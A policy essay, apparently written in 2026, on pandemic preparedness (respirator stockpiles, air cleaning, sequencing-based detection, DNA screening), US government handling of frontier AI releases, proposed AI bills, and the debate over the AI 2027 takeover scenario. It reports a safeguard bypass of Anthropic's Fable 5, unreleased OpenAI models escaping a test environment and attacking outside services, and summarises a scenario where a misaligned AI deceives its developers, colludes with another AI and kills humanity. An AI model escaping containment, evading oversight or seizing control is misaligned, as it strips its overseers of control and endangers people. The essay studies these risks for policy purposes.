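| Stockpile for everyone | $2 billion | Delivery from warehouses | Close to none |
| Stockpile for half, then production | $1 billion | 7 months | 100 million |
| Production only | None | 11 months | 280 million |
| Production only, at twice the rate | None | 7 months | 200 million |
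| Production only, at an unlimited rate | None | 3 months | 120 million |

The half-size stockpile leaves workers less exposed than even an unlimited production rate, because it helps during the three months when the factories make nothing. AI could improve the results in the last three rows by shortening the factories' setup time. Cutting it from three months to one would reduce the 280 million worker-months to 200 million, still twice as many as with the half-size stockpile.

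Designing a respirator takes little of this time, and the difficulty is making tens of millions of them. *Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator* describes one that a team developed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In a fast outbreak, three months could be far too long. *The four pillars* considers a pathogen whose infections double every three days. Once 0.1% of the population was infected, ten more doublings would spread it to nearly everyone in a month. People would slow the spread by staying at home, but essential workers couldn't.

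If it lasts ten years, the full stockpile costs $200 million a year, or $5 per worker, plus storage. The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* uses past pandemics to estimate a 4% to 11% or greater chance of another in the next 20 years. Over that time the country would buy the stockpile twice, for $4 billion. At a 4% chance, the purchase is worthwhile if it would reduce the damage from a pandemic by more than $100 billion, and at 11%, by more than about $36 billion. COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so a stockpile that kept the power on and hospitals staffed could plausibly prevent $100 billion of damage in the United States. Engineered pathogens also make a pandemic more likely than the historical estimate suggests.

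### The stockpile that nobody refilled

The United States has stockpiled respirators before. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95 respirators to prepare for a flu pandemic, according to a Bloomberg News report quoted by The Daily Wire. During the 2009 flu pandemic the government handed out 85 million. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reported in 2020 that the government had not substantially restocked, although a manufacturers' association and a group representing state health officials had urged it to. The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year and gave priority to drugs and equipment for other threats.

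By March 2020 the US national stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators left, plus 5 million that had expired. The usable respirators and 30 million surgical masks together came to about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Officials should have expected the shortage, because modelers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had estimated in 2015 that a pandemic would take 1.7 to 7.3 billion disposable respirators, more than 30 times the national holdings.

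The government then announced that it would buy 500 million N95s over 18 months. At that pace, buying 3.5 billion would have taken more than ten years. By April 9 the stockpile had nearly run out, according to *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020). *Emergency preparedness* cites a survey in which 87% of US nurses had reused a disposable respirator or mask with an infected patient. Hospitals had little in reserve because they received supplies as they used them. Greg Burel, a former director of the stockpile, says in *Report from the COVID-19 Virtual Summit, Disaster Experts Speak Out* that the whole medical market never holds more than about 30 days' worth of most products.

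Australia also let its mask reserve shrink, from 40 million during the 2009 pandemic to 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*.

The managers of the US stockpile had a better excuse for not holding enough N95s than people usually acknowledge. At $0.50 to $1 each, the 3.5 billion needed would have cost $1.75 to $3.5 billion, or three to six years of their entire budget. The masks also expire, and HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'* describes hospitals discovering this five years after the 2009 pandemic. If masks last five years, maintaining a full stockpile would have cost $350 to $700 million a year, possibly more than everything else in the stockpile combined. Replacing just the 85 million would have cost at most $85 million, which the managers could have afforded, but it would have met only about 2% of the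 need.

Expiry is a good objection to stockpiling disposable masks, but a much weaker one to stockpiling reusable respirators, which last more than ten years. Respirators for 40 million workers would cost $2 billion at $50 each, or $680 million at $17 each.

Managers can also rotate the stock by sending older masks to hospitals for ordinary use and replacing them with new ones. FAS recommends this for N95s, arguing that large static stockpiles failed in both 2009 and 2020. But rotating 3.5 billion masks every five years would require hospitals to take 700 million a year. It is more realistic to rotate 40 million reusable respirators over ten years, because that means finding users for 4 million a year, and factories and builders use them as well as hospitals.

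Some of the United States' current stock of protective equipment may already be too old unless the country rotates it. Disposable respirators bought in 2020 and 2021 would be expiring about now if they last as long as the ones from 2009.

### Are general defenses too weak?

Unlike a good vaccine, a respirator protects people only while they wear it, and not when they take it off to eat, sleep or talk to their children. Its rating therefore overstates the protection of anyone who wears it for only part of the time they are exposed. If a worker wears a respirator with protection factor *F* for a share *w* of her exposure time, she inhales a fraction (1 − *w*) + *w* ÷ *F* of the particles she would inhale without it. Her real protection factor is one divided by that fraction.

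| Share of exposure with the respirator on | Real protection, rated 100 | Real protection, rated 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 |

If worn 95% of the time, a respirator rated 10,000 is hardly better than one rated 100, although it can cost many times as much. Comfort and training therefore matter more than a higher rating. Snyder-Beattie assumes that people would wear their respirators properly if infection meant almost certain death, and that they would have safe places to take them off. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a very deadly disease that passes between people. In a milder pandemic, many people would stop wearing respirators, and a specific vaccine would be much better.

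But comparing general defenses with a vaccine is only fair once a vaccine exists. *The four pillars* argues that preparing a treatment for every known threat works well against natural diseases but poorly against a determined attacker, who can choose a threat that isn't on the list or alter a known one so that the treatment fails. General defenses can be less effective than a vaccine as long as they keep enough people well until one arrives.

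### Filtered air and ultraviolet light

Clean indoor air lets people take their respirators off indoors, and it protects them even if they forget about it. Fans can push air through filters that trap particles. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria in the air. One type, far-UVC, penetrates skin and eyes much less than ordinary germicidal light, so far-UVC lamps could run while people are in the room.

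When the infection comes from another person in the room, a filter's benefit depends on how fast it cleans the air. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of six more replacements an hour, the average concentration of particles falls to a quarter. This would help a great deal against ordinary respiratory diseases, but it would help less when two people talk face to face, because the virus can reach the second person before it reaches the filter.

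A pathogen that persisted in soil or dust would be harder to keep out of buildings, because it would come in from outside. *The four pillars* sets a target of 3 to 5 logs of protection for buildings in this case, which means letting in between one particle in 1,000 and one in 100,000. A high-grade filter that stops 99.97% of particles provides about 3.5 logs, but only if all incoming air passes through it. If 1% of the air leaks in around a window, protection falls to about 2 logs, however good the filter is. A fan that keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside can stop air from leaking in by pushing it out through the gaps.

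Hospitals and armored vehicles already use such systems. Finland and Switzerland have shelters built to withstand biological attack for their entire populations, but these would cover only about 0.2% of the world's people. Equipping every home and office in the same way would take many years of construction.

Snyder-Beattie therefore hopes for measures that people could put in place within two weeks. Household insulation might work as an improvised filter if a furnace fan pushes air through it. Triethylene glycol vapor could also help, since it seems to kill pathogens in air and on surfaces. The natural gas industry uses the chemical, and the United States already makes enough in a year to treat all of its industrial floor space continuously.

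Unusually, most of the physical work for these defenses could wait, because the materials exist, but the testing can't. *The four pillars* says the glycol appears very safe to breathe but calls for more studies of its safety and effectiveness, and it describes the household methods as speculative. Snyder-Beattie wants a guide that lets randomly chosen people retrofit a building successfully, and thinks it might cost $5 to $10 million a year until the end of 2027. A guide written during the emergency would be untested, and an improvised filter that doesn't work could be worse than none if people trust it.

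In late 2026, there is still much less evidence for household textiles as filters than for respirators. Coefficient Giving still lists tests of these textiles among the projects it might support. It has also funded Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on far-UVC, glycol vapors and protective equipment.

### Detecting a disease nobody is looking for

Stockpiled respirators don't help if nobody knows that a disease is spreading. An ordinary test looks for one known pathogen, while metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or nasal swabs. Software then searches the fragments for signs of a new or altered pathogen, so an attacker can't avoid detection just by making one that existing tests don't look for. Sequencing could also reveal a disease that spreads for years before it makes anyone seriously ill, as HIV did.

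The nonprofit SecureBio runs such a system with partners in the United States. It considers the method proven but still too slow, as getting from a sample to a usable result takes 14 days. *Building a three day early warning* describes SecureBio's plan to cut this to three days within a year, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data processing rather than new research.

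How much those 11 days help depends on the disease. Suppose the system collects a sample that reveals the outbreak when one person in 10,000 has been infected, and infections then keep doubling at a steady rate.

| Infections double every | Time to get a result | Infected by the time of the warning | Time left until half the population is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 14 days | 0.25% | 23 days |
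| 3 days | 3 days | 0.02% | 34 days |
| 10 days | 14 days | 0.03% | 109 days |
| 10 days | 3 days | 0.01% | 120 days |

Snyder-Beattie wants a warning at least a month before most people would be infected. Only the three-day system gives that much warning for the fast disease, though its extra speed makes little difference for the slower one.

Even 34 days is too short to build a factory or test a vaccine, but it is long enough to hand out existing respirators. Early detection is therefore much more useful to a country that has a stockpile. The country also needs an agreed response, since the officials who ordered the 1976 vaccination had detected the virus early and still didn't know whether it would spread.

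Moulange considers detection one of the few areas of biology that favor defenders, because tools that recognize engineered sequences or trace them to a laboratory give attackers no new ability. Snyder-Beattie thinks an initial detection system that meets his target would cost less than about $100 million a year. The system would protect people only in years when it is funded, whereas a respirator still works in the years after it is bought. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but has run well below that because of the cost of supplies.

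### Screening orders for DNA

Screening synthetic DNA orders is meant to stop an attack before it starts. Before shipping DNA to a laboratory, the company that makes it can compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check that the customer is a legitimate researcher. IFP's researchers and their partners assessed more than 200 points at which somebody could interrupt the making of a biological weapon, and found screening the most promising.

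The technology is cheap. Free programs can compare the sequences, and a study cited by IFP found that AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without making the checks less accurate. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies an annual cost of about £60 million.

Getting companies to screen nucleic acid orders has taken much longer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort back to 2002. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s, but using it remained voluntary for two decades, and companies that screened had to compete with companies that avoided the expense. Faster research, whether by humans or AI, would not have shortened those twenty years by much.

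The United States issued its first binding policy on DNA screening on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

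The policy exempts private laboratories and companies without federal money, and a later president could revise it. The standards agency NIST has to write the rules and test the screening programs, but only if it gets the funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes several experts who welcome the policy but see gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

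How much these gaps matter depends on how many companies screen. IFP modeled an attacker looking for a supplier and found that raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% hardly helps. The benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50% to 60%. IFP's target for 2030 is 80%, with 90% of companies able to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests. If both targets were met, a company picked at random would have about a 72% chance of stopping an attacker's order. That risk would deter some attackers. Hidden tracking devices had a similar effect on car theft, which fell in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one.

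This works only if attackers can't tell which companies screen, so IFP opposes public lists of those that do. The November policy may make that secrecy harder to maintain, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified. A law requiring every company to screen would largely avoid the problem, and two bills before Congress would be a step toward that.

No single country can reach 80%. About 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% are in China and 11% are in the European Union, a total of 69%. But buyers can influence sellers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

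### Money promised and money granted

The largest funding promises of 2026 that include biodefense against engineered pandemics come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced at least $1 billion of investment over the following year and repeated a longer-term commitment of $25 billion, though only part of this money is for biodefense.

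| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Long-term commitment |
| At least $1 billion | Those two areas, jobs and community programs | Expected within a year of March 2026 |
| Over $130 million | AI resilience, including biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | The Foundation was finalizing grants in 2026 |
| $17.2 million | SecureBio's early detection | Granted |

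The third figure comes from *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, who leads the resilience program and says it will favor defenses that work regardless of the pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. The SecureBio grant is less than 0.1% of the $25 billion. In September the Foundation also announced more than $125 million for scientific data, described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), but that money belongs to its life-science program and should not count as biodefense.

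SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. SecureBio says that a separate team with its own budget does the testing and that the grant can be used only for detection.

Coefficient Giving has a longer record, and Snyder-Beattie's program there has directed more than $200 million in grants, according to its *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. That is a large sum for a field where IFP counts fewer than 50 people working full-time on DNA screening. His full plan for equipment, buildings and detection would cost up to five times as much. Other donors are much smaller. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* lists $3 million to help launch an international organization for safer bioscience and $150,000 for Blueprint Biosecurity.

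Grants can also end when donors and governments lose interest, as the history of the US stockpile suggests. Respirators bought in 2027 should still work in 2037, even if interest lapses in the meantime. SecureBio would have to stop monitoring as soon as it could no longer pay for supplies, and NIST can't test screening programs without a budget. One large grant is therefore a reasonable way to buy respirators, but detection and screening need annual funding.

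## An improvised government response: the United States and Mythos in 2026

Laws and government procedures also take time to develop. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the US government had no agreed way to decide whether an AI model was too dangerous to release. Officials spent the next four months working one out and made their two biggest decisions before it was ready.

### From April to August

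Companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Some members of the administration then proposed strict licensing, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with new medicines.

The White House chose a voluntary review instead and planned to sign an executive order on May 21. It canceled the signing a few hours before, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Critics feared that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, or that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

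Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft, before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design the tests and the review. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement.

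On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either version. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

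The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day.

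Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to around 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The administration agreed to a general release on July 8. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

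### What officials had to improvise

The government already had experts at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since 2024, CAISI had been testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. But companies took part voluntarily, and the June order does not mention CAISI by name.

| What officials needed | What existed in April | What they used in June |
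|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | CAISI's voluntary tests | A report by Amazon researchers |
| A threshold for stopping a model | No agreed standard | Case-by-case judgment |
| Power to stop a release | Export controls, meant for other purposes | A ban on foreign users, then a request to OpenAI |
| Rules for early access | Each developer's own choice of partners | Government approval of the partners |

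Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, so they were a poor fit for a gap in the safeguards that an American user could have exploited just as easily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed thresholds to base it on.

A mandatory permit system would need a basis in law, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block one without it. The administration got much the same effect without creating such a system. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, which would make OpenAI's agreement to a limited launch two weeks later voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What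 Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of that launch. Outsiders can't know what OpenAI would have done without the ban, but any company would have considered the risk of a similar one.

Secrecy makes the system harder to judge. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for defense because the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Conner also worries that, under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other.

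The June ban could work only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so officials would have to act before its release. They may have little power to do so, because Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models, as Thorlin explains in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026).

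### Overreacting or having no tools

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that governments that haven't prepared for an AI threat tend to fail either by cracking down too hard, because they have no milder option, or by accepting the danger, because nothing they can do would help.

The June ban looks like the first kind of failure. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. Approved American organizations, which were using Mythos 5 for defense, also lost access to it for two weeks. They could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview, because the ban did not affect Anthropic's other models. Most of the evidence that the government overreacted comes from Anthropic, which had much to lose. But the government's letter gave no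 details of its concern, so there is little evidence to weigh against the company's account.

A shared scale for judging such weaknesses might have prevented the ban. Anthropic began drafting one afterwards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique for bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The companies and CAISI could have written such a scale a year earlier with little effort, since it doesn't depend on any one model.

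The second kind of failure is more likely with irreversible decisions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins give the example of chip exports. If the US military runs short of computing power in a few years, officials cannot recover chips that American companies have already sold abroad.

Improvised bans can also discourage companies from reporting danger. A developer that finds that its next model can help design a pathogen may hesitate to tell officials whose only known response is to shut models down. Officials would then have less time to prepare.

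Reviews before release also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument before the June order, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare building resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. They expect a government that neglects resilience to end up imposing harsher and less effective restrictions.

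Like Toner, they expect controls on AI to erode because other developers can match the best models within months. A government that relies on nonproliferation therefore has to keep extending its controls. It might start by restricting one company's release, then restrict open-weight models, paid access to capable models, and even the movement of researchers between countries. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat all these controls, leaving society with few other defenses against the threat.

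Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to predicted harm, restricts people not responsible for it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June ban had all three features. Voluntary testing before release is much milder by this standard, and they think it could help by giving defenders more time.

They also explain why governments prefer restrictions. To build resilience, Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and schools, hospitals and utilities have to change what they do. A president can restrict a company without any of them. The June order shows the difficulty. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, which was badly needed because maintainers were slow to fix the flaws that Glasswing found. But for research on detecting flaws, it only told the budget office to check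 whether existing grant programs had money to spare.

The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The ban was harsh, and it can't have achieved much if other models could find the same flaws. But it lasted less than three weeks, and officials have not yet imposed the much broader controls that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. More resilience might not have prevented the ban, since Glasswing's partners had been repairing their software for two months when it began.

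The two strategies can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most. A company can patch its own code in that time, which is why Toner considers the delay worth having, but building a respirator factory takes far longer.

### The case against early rules

Rules written early may use the wrong criteria. The June order defines the models it covers by their hacking ability, because Mythos had just made hacking the most urgent concern. The order might not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone engineer a biological virus. If Congress had written the same definition into law, correcting it could have taken years.

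Kapoor and Narayanan describe a worse mistake from the history of encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications, so it put export controls on the software and proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials correctly predicted that criminals would use the technology, but they underestimated how much everyone else would need it for defense.

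Early rules can also keep the best models from defenders. OpenAI made this objection when it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI also wanted to sell the model, but its point has support, since the government approved around 20 companies and Anthropic had estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the best security tools. Anthropic's new filter has a similar drawback, because it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

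Even a short government review of a new closed model uses up part of the defenders' head start if developers of open-weight models keep to their own schedule and other defenders have to wait for the review to end. Open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests.

| Length of review | Share of a 4-month head start | Share of a 7-month head start |
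|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the June order) | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days (the May draft) | 74% | 42% |

The shorter window in the final order therefore helped defense, whatever the motives of the people who lobbied for it. The delay still has some use, because government agencies can check their own systems with the model during the review.

Some critics worry more about who will control the review. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, fears that the review could favor established companies, which can more easily withstand the delay. The James Madison Institute warns that any control point created with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration.

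These are good reasons to be careful about what an early law contains, but weaker reasons to have no law. Congress had not created a licensing system, but in June developers faced an unpredictable form of licensing anyway, with no published standard. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry were yearning for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden.

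The swine flu program suggests a compromise. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have decided separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to give it. Congress could likewise create a power to stop a dangerous release without deciding now which models to stop. It could require officials to give written reasons for each order, let the developer appeal to a court, and make the order expire unless officials renew it. Technical thresholds could stay outside the law so that CAISI can revise them. Conner and Anthropic both want roughly this kind of power, although Anthropic's draft bill suggests that the company wants a narrow one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

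### What the government is building

On September 16 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Thirteen days later the White House announced another voluntary arrangement. Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

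The companies have to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Their deadlines for control standards and board reviews come in January, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check. Three months from signing to the first deadline is still fast for a government program. But the accord is not binding, so a company can ignore the auditors if their advice becomes too expensive.

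The Institute for Progress has proposed 23 measures to prepare for automated AI research. It wants Congress to give CAISI the authority to advise senior officials directly and at least $84 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of private investment in generative AI in 2024. It also proposes joint guidelines with China for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and a fully verifiable data center, which would help rival countries check each other's compliance with an agreement. The data center would take a long time because the verification equipment must be invented before it can be built.

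The institute also tries to make "pacing" AI research more precise. It would first identify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, societal resilience or new uses of existing AI. This resembles Cotra's plan for crunch time, except that officials would agree on the trigger beforehand. The institute chose measures that cost little or have other benefits, so most would still be worthwhile if AI research never sped up.

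*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |
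| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

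Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it covers models that companies use only internally. Its biggest problem is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The current Congress also ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

| SAFE AI Act becomes law | Most measures start |
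|---|---|
| January 2027 | July 2028 |
| July 2027 | January 2029 |
| January 2028 | July 2029 |

The first date is very optimistic. With the second, the law would take full effect in the month a new president takes office. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, so the limits on capability growth could take effect after the growth they are meant to control. METR's simple forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would leave enough time.

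AI could shorten the wait a little by drafting standards and tests, but it could do little to speed up hiring evaluators, getting them security clearances or consulting the public. Congress could save more time by funding CAISI to start this work before the law passes.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the law's standards and testing requirements would not yet be in force. For up to 18 months, the government would be in much the same position as in June 2026, but with a clearer legal power. A severity scale and a well-staffed CAISI would be most useful during that period.

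### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Companies could in principle slow down without waiting for Congress. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. According to the Institute for Progress, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also suggested they would support managing the pace. But a company that slows down alone falls behind. If five companies halved their pace for a year and a sixth did not, the sixth would gain six months' worth of progress on the others. The companies would therefore want an agreement, but American antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky.

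The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others by their effects on competition. A promise to delay new models could fall into either group, because it would keep better products from customers.

Safety is a weak defense even in the second group. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Customers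 who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing would be a serious risk for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

The law allows each company to slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask Congress for rules. If the government then requires all of them to slow down, they need no agreement with one another. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would work this way. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but customers could still sue.

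The Defense Production Act offers another route, because it gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised for national defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. It took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. It is unclear whether the act could also cover an agreement to slow AI research, but government lawyers could find out now and draft an agreement for companies to sign if needed.

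## Could defenses stop a hostile superintelligence? The dispute over AI 2027

A superintelligence that wanted to take over would be a harder opponent than the attackers discussed so far, who have mostly been people using AI as a tool. It could plan an attack better than any person, and society might be relying on it to design the defenses. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, publicly disagreed about whether defenses could still make a difference.

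The dispute is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published that April. They considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain automates its research with a model called Agent-4, which develops goals of its own. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of this. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model.

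In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. By 2028 the successor advises the government, runs a growing robot economy and has a secret agreement with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. In 2029 the two AIs hand over to Consensus-1, a system they designed together. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The scenario also has a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

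### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted the fast timeline for the sake of argument and asked why rapid progress would help only the attacker. In the scenario, cancer and aging are cured by 2029, yet a year later people are about as easy to infect as in 2025. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings to protect against infection.

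He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together that is a factor of 18, which he thought would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

That leaves little margin, though. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined an engineered plague in which each infected person infects 18 others. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring that down to exactly one, the point at which an outbreak stops growing. But in the same interview he expected clean air to cut transmission by half, or perhaps more. If clean air cut it by a factor of 2 instead of 4, each person would still infect two others, and the outbreak would double with every round of infection. The defenses would then delay the disease a great deal but not stop it.

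Buterin is also more optimistic about computer security than most experts, as he admits. He argues that once everyone has an AI that finds every bug, developers will run it before they release their code, leaving attackers nothing to find. He expects some flaws to survive, either because human intentions are hard to specify or because a program doesn't need much security, but not in the systems that keep people alive. If millions of superintelligent AIs can't write secure code, he adds, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

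Computer security may end up there, but a takeover attempt could come during the transition, while many known flaws are still unpatched, as they were after Project Glasswing.

Buterin wants people to protect themselves from manipulation with AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser that is only slightly less capable. Giving everyone one would take too long in a fast takeoff, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and engineers who make the main decisions.

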